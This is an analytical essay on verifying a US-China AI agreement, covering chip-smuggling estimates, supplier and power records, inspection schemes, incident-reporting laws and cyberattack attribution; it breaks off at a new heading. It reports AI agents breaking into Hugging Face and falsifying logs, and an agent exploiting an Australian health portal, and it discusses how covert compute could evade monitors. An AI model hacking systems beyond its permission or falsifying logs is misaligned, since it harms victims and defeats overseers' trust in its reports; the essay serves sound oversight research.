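Suppose that the United States and China agreed to declare all their AI chips, and China declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Both that number and 900,000 fall within Epoch AI's estimated range. If China actually had 900,000, the 500,000 it hid could perform 10^26 operations in about six days. Inspectors could use the estimate to catch an absurdly low declaration, but not to distinguish an honest one from one that hid many times more chips than are needed to break the limit.

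Smuggled chips are also only part of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely. A separate calculation, based on how much compute China's models need for training and use, gave nearly the same result. This agreement is encouraging, but the analysts are confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude and would be "shocked" if it were much more accurate than that.

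Treaty inspectors would have better information than these researchers. They could compare the serial numbers of the chips they found with the manufacturers' lists. Each match would remove a chip from the missing total, so the estimate would depend less on the guess about detection rates. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so an honest declaration would not require Chinese sellers to admit to a crime there, though it might expose their foreign suppliers. The hardest chips to count would be those made in China before the agreement, because the government under inspection would control both the factory records and the sites.

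### Supplier records

Many companies would notice an undeclared data center being supplied. The chip manufacturer knows how many chips it has made, the server manufacturer knows who ordered the servers, and the vendor may send staff to the site. CNAS (2025), drawing on journalists' interviews with sellers, reports that one smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia to check that the equipment was properly installed.

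Records are most useful when investigators compare them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. An order too big for the customer's known data centers is a good reason to investigate, and an inspector can spot it without finding the secret site. The US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to that company long before the indictment became public. Governments may therefore detect much more than Epoch AI's list of public cases suggests.

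But a seller can have accurate production figures and still be wrong about who the buyer is. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Heim, an analyst at the research organization RAND, described how TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for the Chinese technology company Huawei after taking the order from a proxy. A die is the piece of silicon at the center of a chip. Heim estimated that these dies provided about 1 million H100-equivalents of computing power, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. He blames a lack of basic checks at TSMC.

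This is strong evidence that the supply of new chips is not easy to control just because few factories make them. It also shows why keeping records is useful, since the factory's own figures could later be used to correct the inventory.

A new US rule should produce better records of who uses chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data center has needed a license if the center gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that officials will treat a data center as a potential violator if it doesn't answer questions about its customers. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips make up a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. For a treaty, renting is a separate problem from smuggling, because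 an inspector could find every rented chip where its owner declared it and still not know which country's model it was training.

### Electricity records

Electricity bills show how much the machines have worked over time, which satellite images and chip counts do not. An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment use about 1 kilowatt, so a cluster of 100,000 would use about 70 gigawatt-hours in the 29 days it needs to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 would take ten times as long and use the same amount of energy. Energy use therefore tracks the total number of operations, which is what the promise limits.

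The conversion depends on the type of chip. By the earlier figures for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, the same training run would take about 150 gigawatt-hours, and newer Nvidia chips would need less than H100s. Inspectors who knew the chip type could use a low meter reading to rule out a violation. A high reading would show only that a violation was possible, since serving an existing model to customers also uses electricity. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish training from serving by power use if a state were trying to mislead the inspectors.

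Investigators also need someone to give them the records. The rival state in the opening example could not expect a grid company owned by the suspected government to be as open as the Memphis utility. A site that generates its own power may not appear in grid records, although it would still have to buy turbines and fuel. Without cooperation, electricity records are mainly useful for checking sites that investigators already suspect.

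### Interviews, leaks and intercepted messages

People who work on an AI project can explain what it is for, which inspectors can't learn from chips or power meters. An engineer might be able to say whether the machines are training a new model or running an old one, a difference that satellites can't detect. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, from how a company trains its models to how many chips a factory makes. Both methods have a long history in arms control.

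Leaks can also provide numbers that a chip count lacks. In July 2026, someone leaked remarks that Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had made to investors. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Liang wanted 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could give him only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all its customers. An outsider could hardly have learned these numbers from images. But Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, since he was explaining to investors why his company was short of compute, so a careful analyst would check his numbers against factory data.

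A finished AI model can sometimes also hint at which chips were used to make it. ChinaTalk describes an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies carry a "fingerprint" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The companies could only have rented or smuggled those chips. Renting them abroad was generally legal at the time, so even a reliable fingerprint would not prove a violation.

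The same ambiguity affects the best-known accusation. A White House official said that Moonshot, which developed the Kimi K3 model, had used restricted chips. According to Transformer, he left open whether smugglers had brought them into China or the company had accessed them remotely in Thailand. China's government has disputed the allegations, according to The Straits Times.

Intercepted messages could settle such questions, and American agencies may already have some, though little about this is public. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize" ways of monitoring AI compute without another country's help, which suggests that its experts think the present methods fall short. A government may also be unable to show anyone an intercept without revealing how it obtained it.

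Past nuclear and biological programs give a rough idea of how long a state can keep a big program secret. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, the civilian cover for much of its biological weapons work, in the early 1970s. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments did not grasp its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for most of the 1980s while international inspectors visited its declared sites. The inspectors found the equipment in 1991, after Iraq had lost a war and a defector had described the program. Syria began building a hidden reactor in about 2001, and foreign intelligence services identified it in 2007 with the help of photographs taken inside it.

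These secrets lasted roughly 16, 9 and 6 years. The sample leaves out any program that nobody has discovered, so it understates how long secrecy lasts. But a rival may learn of a program long before the public does. Soviet spies were reporting from inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, while it was still secret from most Americans.

An AI violation may be over before anyone exposes it. People will probably expose a covert project that has to run for ten years, but they are much less likely to expose a single training run that lasts a month, unless an informant is already in place.

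### How much could China hide? The *AI 2040* estimate

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, is the most detailed public attempt to combine these methods. It presents its recommendation, called Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and to delay it until 2040. Because neither government trusts the other, each has to be confident that the other can't gain much by hiding chips.

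Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the verification scheme. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario, so he is not neutral. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can audit. Most existing chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to most of the others. Alexander says this would account for 98.5% of chips. A summary of the plan by Rodriguez and Cox similarly puts about 99% of AI compute in large data centers that governments could declare.

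The scenario's supplement on covert projects formally estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion below a follow-up post, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. It is an 80% range, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the American effort to prevent it are competent.

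The percentages sound small, but the scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The discussion gives a median of 1.5 million, which, according to one reply, does not yet allow for detection. Even 200,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. The scenario's claim is therefore that a covert project would fall too far behind the legal projects to be dangerous, not that it would be unable to cross a fixed limit.

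The argument depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that ten times less compute makes an "intelligence explosion" six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect as the first, a project with 1% of the compute would be 36 times slower:

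6 × 6 = 36 (range: 3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 12 to 8 × 8 = 64)

A development that takes a well-supplied project one year would then take the covert one between 12 and 64 years. This fits Alexander's statement that the hidden compute would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. Informants would also have about as long as it took to expose Biopreparat. But the factor of six comes from a model, not measurement, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The project says that most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now, and that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

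Several of the other assumptions look optimistic. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips was already about 3% of world compute at the end of 2025, twice the top of the *AI 2040* range. The two figures are compatible, because smuggled chips may be in data centers that China would declare, and 660,000 would be only 0.3% of the scenario's much larger stock in 2029. But the low percentage relies on the legal stock growing about ninefold. China might also prepare for longer than a year, which could give it a larger hidden stock at the start.

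Competent American enforcement is perhaps the most doubtful assumption. TSMC filled Huawei's order while US export controls were in force, and Heim calls the government's responses to such failures "too little, too late". ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether the Commerce Department will enforce the November 2026 rule on rented chips. A treaty would give inspectors powers that export officials lack, so these past failures don't prove that enforcement under a treaty would fail, but they are a reason to give more weight to the upper end of the range.

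The condition about "unambiguous" evidence, by contrast, makes the estimate higher. The estimate is of how much China could hide without being caught beyond doubt, and the amount it could hide without arousing any suspicion must be smaller. Another government might know of missing serial numbers and a suspicious shipment, and have a nervous informant, long before it had proof.

Critics have concentrated on software. One commenter in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement argues that researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which a covert project could then use. Another critic estimates that the human brain needs about as much computing power as one H100, so the hidden 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be far more than enough for a program that could learn as efficiently as a brain does.

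The project's defenders reply that Plan A accounts for this problem. Because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips don't, the plan lets legal projects grow mainly by adding chips and tries to slow how fast algorithms improve. The critic then raises the strongest objection in the exchange, asking what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms by itself. The plan's best answer is that a project short of compute would also run fewer experiments, but this again depends on the factor of six.

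Tom Davidson, another critic, objects to the growing stock of legal chips, which he compares to "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly use those chips for the research it had prevented. The AI Futures Project is open to a version that limits compute instead, and says it might be easier to enforce. But with a smaller legal stock, the same number of hidden chips would be a larger share of the world's total, and a covert project would be less far behind.

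### Training spread over many sites

Detection becomes harder if a violator doesn't need to keep its chips together. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one building constantly exchange their adjustments to the model. In distributed training, groups of chips at different sites work on the same model and exchange adjustments over longer connections. Scher and Thiergart expect companies to use a few large data centers as long as large training runs are legal. They think a ban would give a violator a reason to spread the work out, perhaps among sites with about 5,000 chips each.

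A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 5 MW, half the minimum that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. One such site would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. Twenty could do it in 29 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster. Communication between sites would slow them down, but even at half that efficiency they would need only about two months.

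| Chips at one site | Approximate power | Time for one site to reach 10^26 operations | Sites needed for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 0.8 MW | 10 years | 132 |
| 5,000 | 5 MW | 19 months | 20 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 1 |

Spreading 100,000 missing chips across twenty buildings instead of one doesn't change the chip count. But inspectors can't visit every office with a few AI chips, so an agreement would probably exempt small sites. Distributed training makes any exemption risky. A threshold of 10,000 chips would leave all twenty sites unchecked. A threshold of 760, the figure in the new American rule on rented chips, would cover them. But inspectors would then have to monitor far more lawful businesses, and each one would add errors to the inventory.

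Spreading the chips across many sites also creates new evidence. Twenty sites need twenty sets of technicians and suppliers, any of whom may talk or leave records. The sites also have to exchange a lot of data. For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the capacity of the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to send answers to users, but not for the group to take part efficiently in a shared training run. Inspectors could check this limit without reading any code, but they would need to be inside the data center.

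## How would a violation inside a known data center or company come to light?

Suppose the owner of the unexplained building declares it and lets inspectors in. They count 100,000 H100s, whose serial numbers all match the manufacturer's list. The owner says the chips only serve existing models to customers, which the promise allows. The racks would look the same if some of the chips were training a model above the limit.

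*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts, describes in detail how inspectors could detect a violation inside a known data center or company. Its methods cover work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, so they could miss a much smaller violation.

### Declared work and everything else

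The scheme starts with declarations. The owner reports which chips it has and what each large job did, including the code, the data and the resulting model. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The declared jobs happened as described.
- Those jobs comply with the rule.
- The declared chips did no other large jobs.
- No large group of chips is missing from the declaration, which is the problem of undeclared sites.

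If all four are true, a large violation is possible only by combining small violations of different kinds. A violator needs only one gap, so Baker and colleagues judge a scheme by its weakest check. Even perfect tests of the declared models would achieve little if a tenth of the building's chips were running something else. That tenth would be 10,000 H100s, enough to break the limit within a year.

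One proposal has six layers of verification. Each is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could cover all four points on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the code and data they ran | Very hard to secure, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Added devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
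| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted chips check whether the declared work explains it | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
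| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers also protect each other. To tamper with the chips' security features, a state would need engineers to find flaws or alter a design, and any of them might reveal it. The scheme uses satellite images, financial audits and security cameras only as supplements, because a determined state could probably get around them.

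### Rerunning a sample of the work

An inspector could check a declared training run by repeating the whole thing, but that would cost as much as the original. It is much cheaper to repeat a few randomly chosen pieces:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model's numbers, called a checkpoint. It declares these checkpoints along with the code, the training data and the order in which it used the data.
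2. Once the operator has committed itself to these records, the inspector picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random.
3. The inspector loads the first checkpoint of a pair onto trusted chips, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
4. The inspector looks for signs that someone made up the records without doing the training. For instance, the starting numbers and the order of the data should be verifiably random, and each checkpoint should show that the model remembers the data it has just seen.

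Even an honest operator's results may not match exactly, because they depend on the type of chip and on small random effects in the hardware, so the inspector must decide in advance how large a difference to accept. In some training experiments, the random effects were small compared with the signs of cheating, but researchers have done only limited testing of these methods, and nobody has shown that they would catch every forgery. If the chips were serving a finished model, the inspector would rerun a sample of users' requests and compare the answers.

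The size of the sample determines what the check can catch. If a rerun always exposes a false segment, then:

chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − share of segments that are false)^(number of segments checked)

If 10% of the segments are false, an inspector who checks 30 has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If only 1% are false, checking 30 gives a 26% chance, and the inspector would need to check about 300 to reach 95%.

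Checking a given number of segments takes less computation if the operator divides the training run more finely. A run of 10^26 operations takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s. If the operator divides it into 1,000 segments, checking 30 of them means repeating 3% of the work, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s almost three months. With 100,000 segments, the same cluster could check 30 in less than a day, but the operator would have to store a hundred times as many checkpoints.

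A successful rerun is good evidence that the declared job took place. It doesn't show that the building did nothing else. For that, inspectors need another subtraction:

unexplained computing = computing the chips performed − computing the declared jobs needed

They would estimate the first term from power meters and other sensors. Warning signs would include jobs that seem unnecessarily slow or use more power than they should. If the estimate were uncertain by 5%, however, 5,000 of the 100,000 chips could be doing undeclared work within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, and they expect that tolerance to shrink as algorithms improve.

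### What is ready now

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a secret AI project.

Some of the chip features also exist. Confidential Computing lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's secrets. Companies including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. It is useful between parties who broadly trust each other, but much weaker against a government that controls the building and perhaps the chip factory. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost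 $120 billion.

Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because engineers could add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But as of 2025, no complete method existed for confirming from intercepted data that a cluster had run only its declared job. Suitable sensors and jointly guarded clusters also needed development. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million announced for 2025. Together, that would buy between about 200 and 470 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

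They expect the technical layers to remain beatable until this work is done. If the two states signed their agreement now, they would have to rely mainly on people for evidence of what happens inside a declared site.

### Why an honest government might refuse inspection

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also give the inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

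Daley recalls this episode in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, and argues that AI inspections would face a similar conflict. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how heavily the chips were used. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. It could also expose how a company organizes its most valuable industrial process.

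Daley therefore proposes that disclosures should be "filterable", meaning that inspectors receive the answer about compliance separately from everything else. The inspected party should also be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to rely on a promise to ignore other secrets.

One way this might work is the jointly guarded cluster in the RAND paper. The inspecting state supplies and secures the chips so that it can trust the calculation, while the inspected state guards the room and controls everything that leaves it. The model, code and data go in, and perhaps only "pass" or "fail" comes out.

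Daley points out that a series of compliance reports, even very short ones, may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The rival can also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI. Better analysis would therefore help catch violations but also make every disclosure riskier. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether filtering could work against a hostile state. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent may not want any monitoring.

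Strict filtering would also make the evidence less useful. An inspector who sees only "fail" can't tell a serious violation from a faulty record, and has little evidence to show others. Human auditors could design new tests in response to an odd result, but they would remember what they learned. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might one day do this work, since the parties could erase the AI's memory afterwards. In 2025 they thought it was unclear when such systems would be reliable enough.

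### When does a company have to report an incident?

Until a treaty provides for such inspections, evidence from inside AI companies will come mainly from legally required reports and employee disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on both. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while giving public bodies the power to check. According to the report, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

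California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls.

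The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

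| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when | The company becomes aware of the incident | The company discovers the incident | The company determines that an incident occurred |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
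| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower directive applies | Ban on retaliation; employees can sue | No special protection; general labor law applies |

All these deadlines depend on what the company knows. A company that doesn't look for incidents may never trigger a deadline, and one that finds something makes the first judgment about whether it counts as a reportable incident. The fines may not change that judgment much. SB 53's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If such a company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine for keeping quiet would be $100,000, although lawsuits and lost customers could cost far more.

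A law's definition of a reportable incident can leave out serious events. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The agents had falsified logs, which sounds like the deception the law mentions, but SB 53 counts deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

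Unreleased models are even harder for outsiders to notice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report before releasing a new model. For models used only internally, they must send the state a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. A powerful model could therefore exist for months before the state learned of it, and the state would then have only the company's account.

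A missing public document is easier to notice. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this in its headline as only a possible violation. Anyone could check whether the assessments were public, but their absence wouldn't show whether OpenAI had done them or what the results were.

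### The Medicare breach

A 2026 case in Australia shows that an incident can stay unknown for a long time even when the company doesn't seem to have planned to hide it. The fullest chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November and that Information Age summarized in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was testing an internal agent by asking it to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without logging in. It read parts of internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small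 test file.

Australian government systems failed to detect an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the portal didn't hold individual medical data.

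OpenAI had missed the breach too. Its security team documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. They noticed the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't know until nine days after the email. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September.

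The breach happened on 18 June by American dates, 84 days before OpenAI emailed the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for about 55 of those days. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the remaining 29. OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August under a 15-day rule, or by 15 August under a 72-hour rule. To shorten the first 55 days, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents.

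None of the three laws would clearly have helped Australia. The breach injured nobody, so it probably fell below California's threshold, and even if it had been reported there, the report would not have gone to the Australian government. Australia had no equivalent law. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to its parliament that they could choose whether to report breaches and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

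OpenAI's voluntary reporting was a poor substitute. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models, along with six cases, which don't appear to include the Medicare breach. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. This makes sense while a vulnerability remains open, but it means the public hears last about the incidents that harm people outside the company. Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted the company's procedures were "not up to scratch here".

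Officials first mentioned OpenAI activity on three other government sites, but Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* reports that later checks found only normal access to public information there. Whether anyone committed a crime is unsettled. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the agent as having broken no current law, but it also reports that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

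On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a law in 2027 that will require companies to report breaches and misbehaving AI, with a new regulator to test models and impose penalties. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from those penalties. This would give them more reason to report, but a company that wants to stay silent will still consider the chance of someone else finding out, which was probably low in the Medicare case.

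### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

When neither the company nor the victim reports an incident, employees are the main alternative source. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published a detailed report on it in late August.

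Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was part of his job, and believes he actually lost it because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to speak. Their statements appear in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

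OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also says it found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. The company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it is finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

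The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization, which fits part of both accounts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers may not know all of its reasons for firing them. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule but OpenAI would have overlooked the violation in employees who criticized it less.

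Whistleblower law may not protect contact with an outside evaluator such as METR. California's SB 53 bans retaliation against certain safety staff who report a serious danger, but only if they report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify, but he would probably have to show that they concerned a specific and substantial danger and that they led to his dismissal.

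The effect on other employees could matter more for verification than who was right. As a rough illustration, suppose that everyone who knows about a violation has the same small chance of reporting it and decides independently:

chance that somebody reports = 1 − (1 − chance that each person reports)^(number of people who know)

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. If fear halved each person's chance, the overall chance would fall to 76%. For a secret project with ten people, it would fall from about 10% to 5%. But employees influence each other, so a well-publicized dismissal might silence many of them at once.

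Baker and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face meetings between inspectors and employees, limited to agreed questions about compliance. If everyone had to attend, an employer would find it harder to tell who had reported something. The agreed questions would also show staff what they could discuss without revealing trade secrets. OpenAI's planned assessors could fill part of this role, but as contractors of the company they would be less independent than treaty inspectors. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer employees may know enough to expose a violation, although someone will probably still have to run the data centers and give the orders.

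## After harm is done, how is it traced to AI and to those responsible?

If no sensor, audit or employee reveals a violation, the first sign of it may be the damage. Suppose an agreement forbids using AI to attack power grids, and hackers then cut off electricity to part of a country. To accuse a rival government of crossing that red line, investigators have to attribute the attack, which means connecting the damage to a tool, the tool to the operator who ran it, and the operator to a sponsor, such as a state that ordered or paid for the attack.

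The accusation fails if any link is wrong. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that the hackers used AI. If they did, it is 80% likely that a certain group ran it, and if that group ran it, 60% likely that the rival government gave the order. The whole accusation is then slightly more likely to be false than true:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.46

Real investigators can rarely justify such exact figures. Rid and Buchanan (2014) warn in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that mathematical models of intrusions can imply more precision than analysts have.

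### Evidence for each link in a cyberattack

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels that roughly match these links. Technical analysts work out how the attackers got in. Operational analysts reconstruct the design of the whole attack and build a profile of the attackers. At the strategic level, officials judge who is responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows with each level, because malicious code can show how an intruder entered a network but rarely shows the motive.

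| Link | Typical evidence | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to tool | Malicious code, login records, network traffic | Whether a person or an AI system chose the steps |
| Tool to operator | Reused servers, rare code, working hours, language, account details | Whether someone else shared, bought or imitated them |
| Operator to sponsor | Intercepted messages, informants, ties to a government office | Whether the sponsor ordered the attack or only tolerated it |

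Rare code can be strong evidence of who wrote a program. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. Working hours are weaker evidence. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they showed that the officers' malware checked for instructions during business hours in Shanghai and stopped at lunchtime. That fits the accusation, but Rid and Buchanan note that such patterns, like traces of language, are easy to fake.

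Investigators often have to identify an individual before they can connect an operator to a sponsor. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration records to trace the hacker "cpyy" to a real person, then found that person's online photo album. Pictures in a folder named "office" led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Intelligence agencies can draw on more kinds of evidence. After hackers broke into US military and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators combined computer evidence with intercepts, informants and old images of suspect buildings. They also looked for newly installed communications equipment, and eventually attributed the attacks to Russia with reasonable certainty.

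Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* notes that governments have publicly attributed many of the most significant attacks. For example, Britain and EU members blamed Russia's FSB security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid that could have left 500,000 people without electricity, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. To prove a violation of a red line on AI attacks, investigators would also have to show that AI carried out the attack, because identifying the sponsor doesn't establish that.

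Proof of state backing can also mean several things. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (Herpig, 2025) uses a scale on which a state may merely encourage an attack or integrate the attackers into its own operations. How much involvement makes the state legally responsible is a separate question.

AI weakens some traditional clues to who carried out an attack. A complex attack used to suggest an organization with skilled staff. The FBI now warns that Artex, a set of AI agents designed for security testing, lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Agents can also work at all hours and write fluently in languages their operator doesn't know, so the timing and language of an attack are weaker clues to who the operator is.

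But AI creates new evidence too. An operator has to tell the agents what to do, usually in ordinary language, and the software may save every instruction. A saved instruction can show directly what the operator wanted, which the analysts Rid and Buchanan describe usually had to infer.

### How investigators can tell that AI was used

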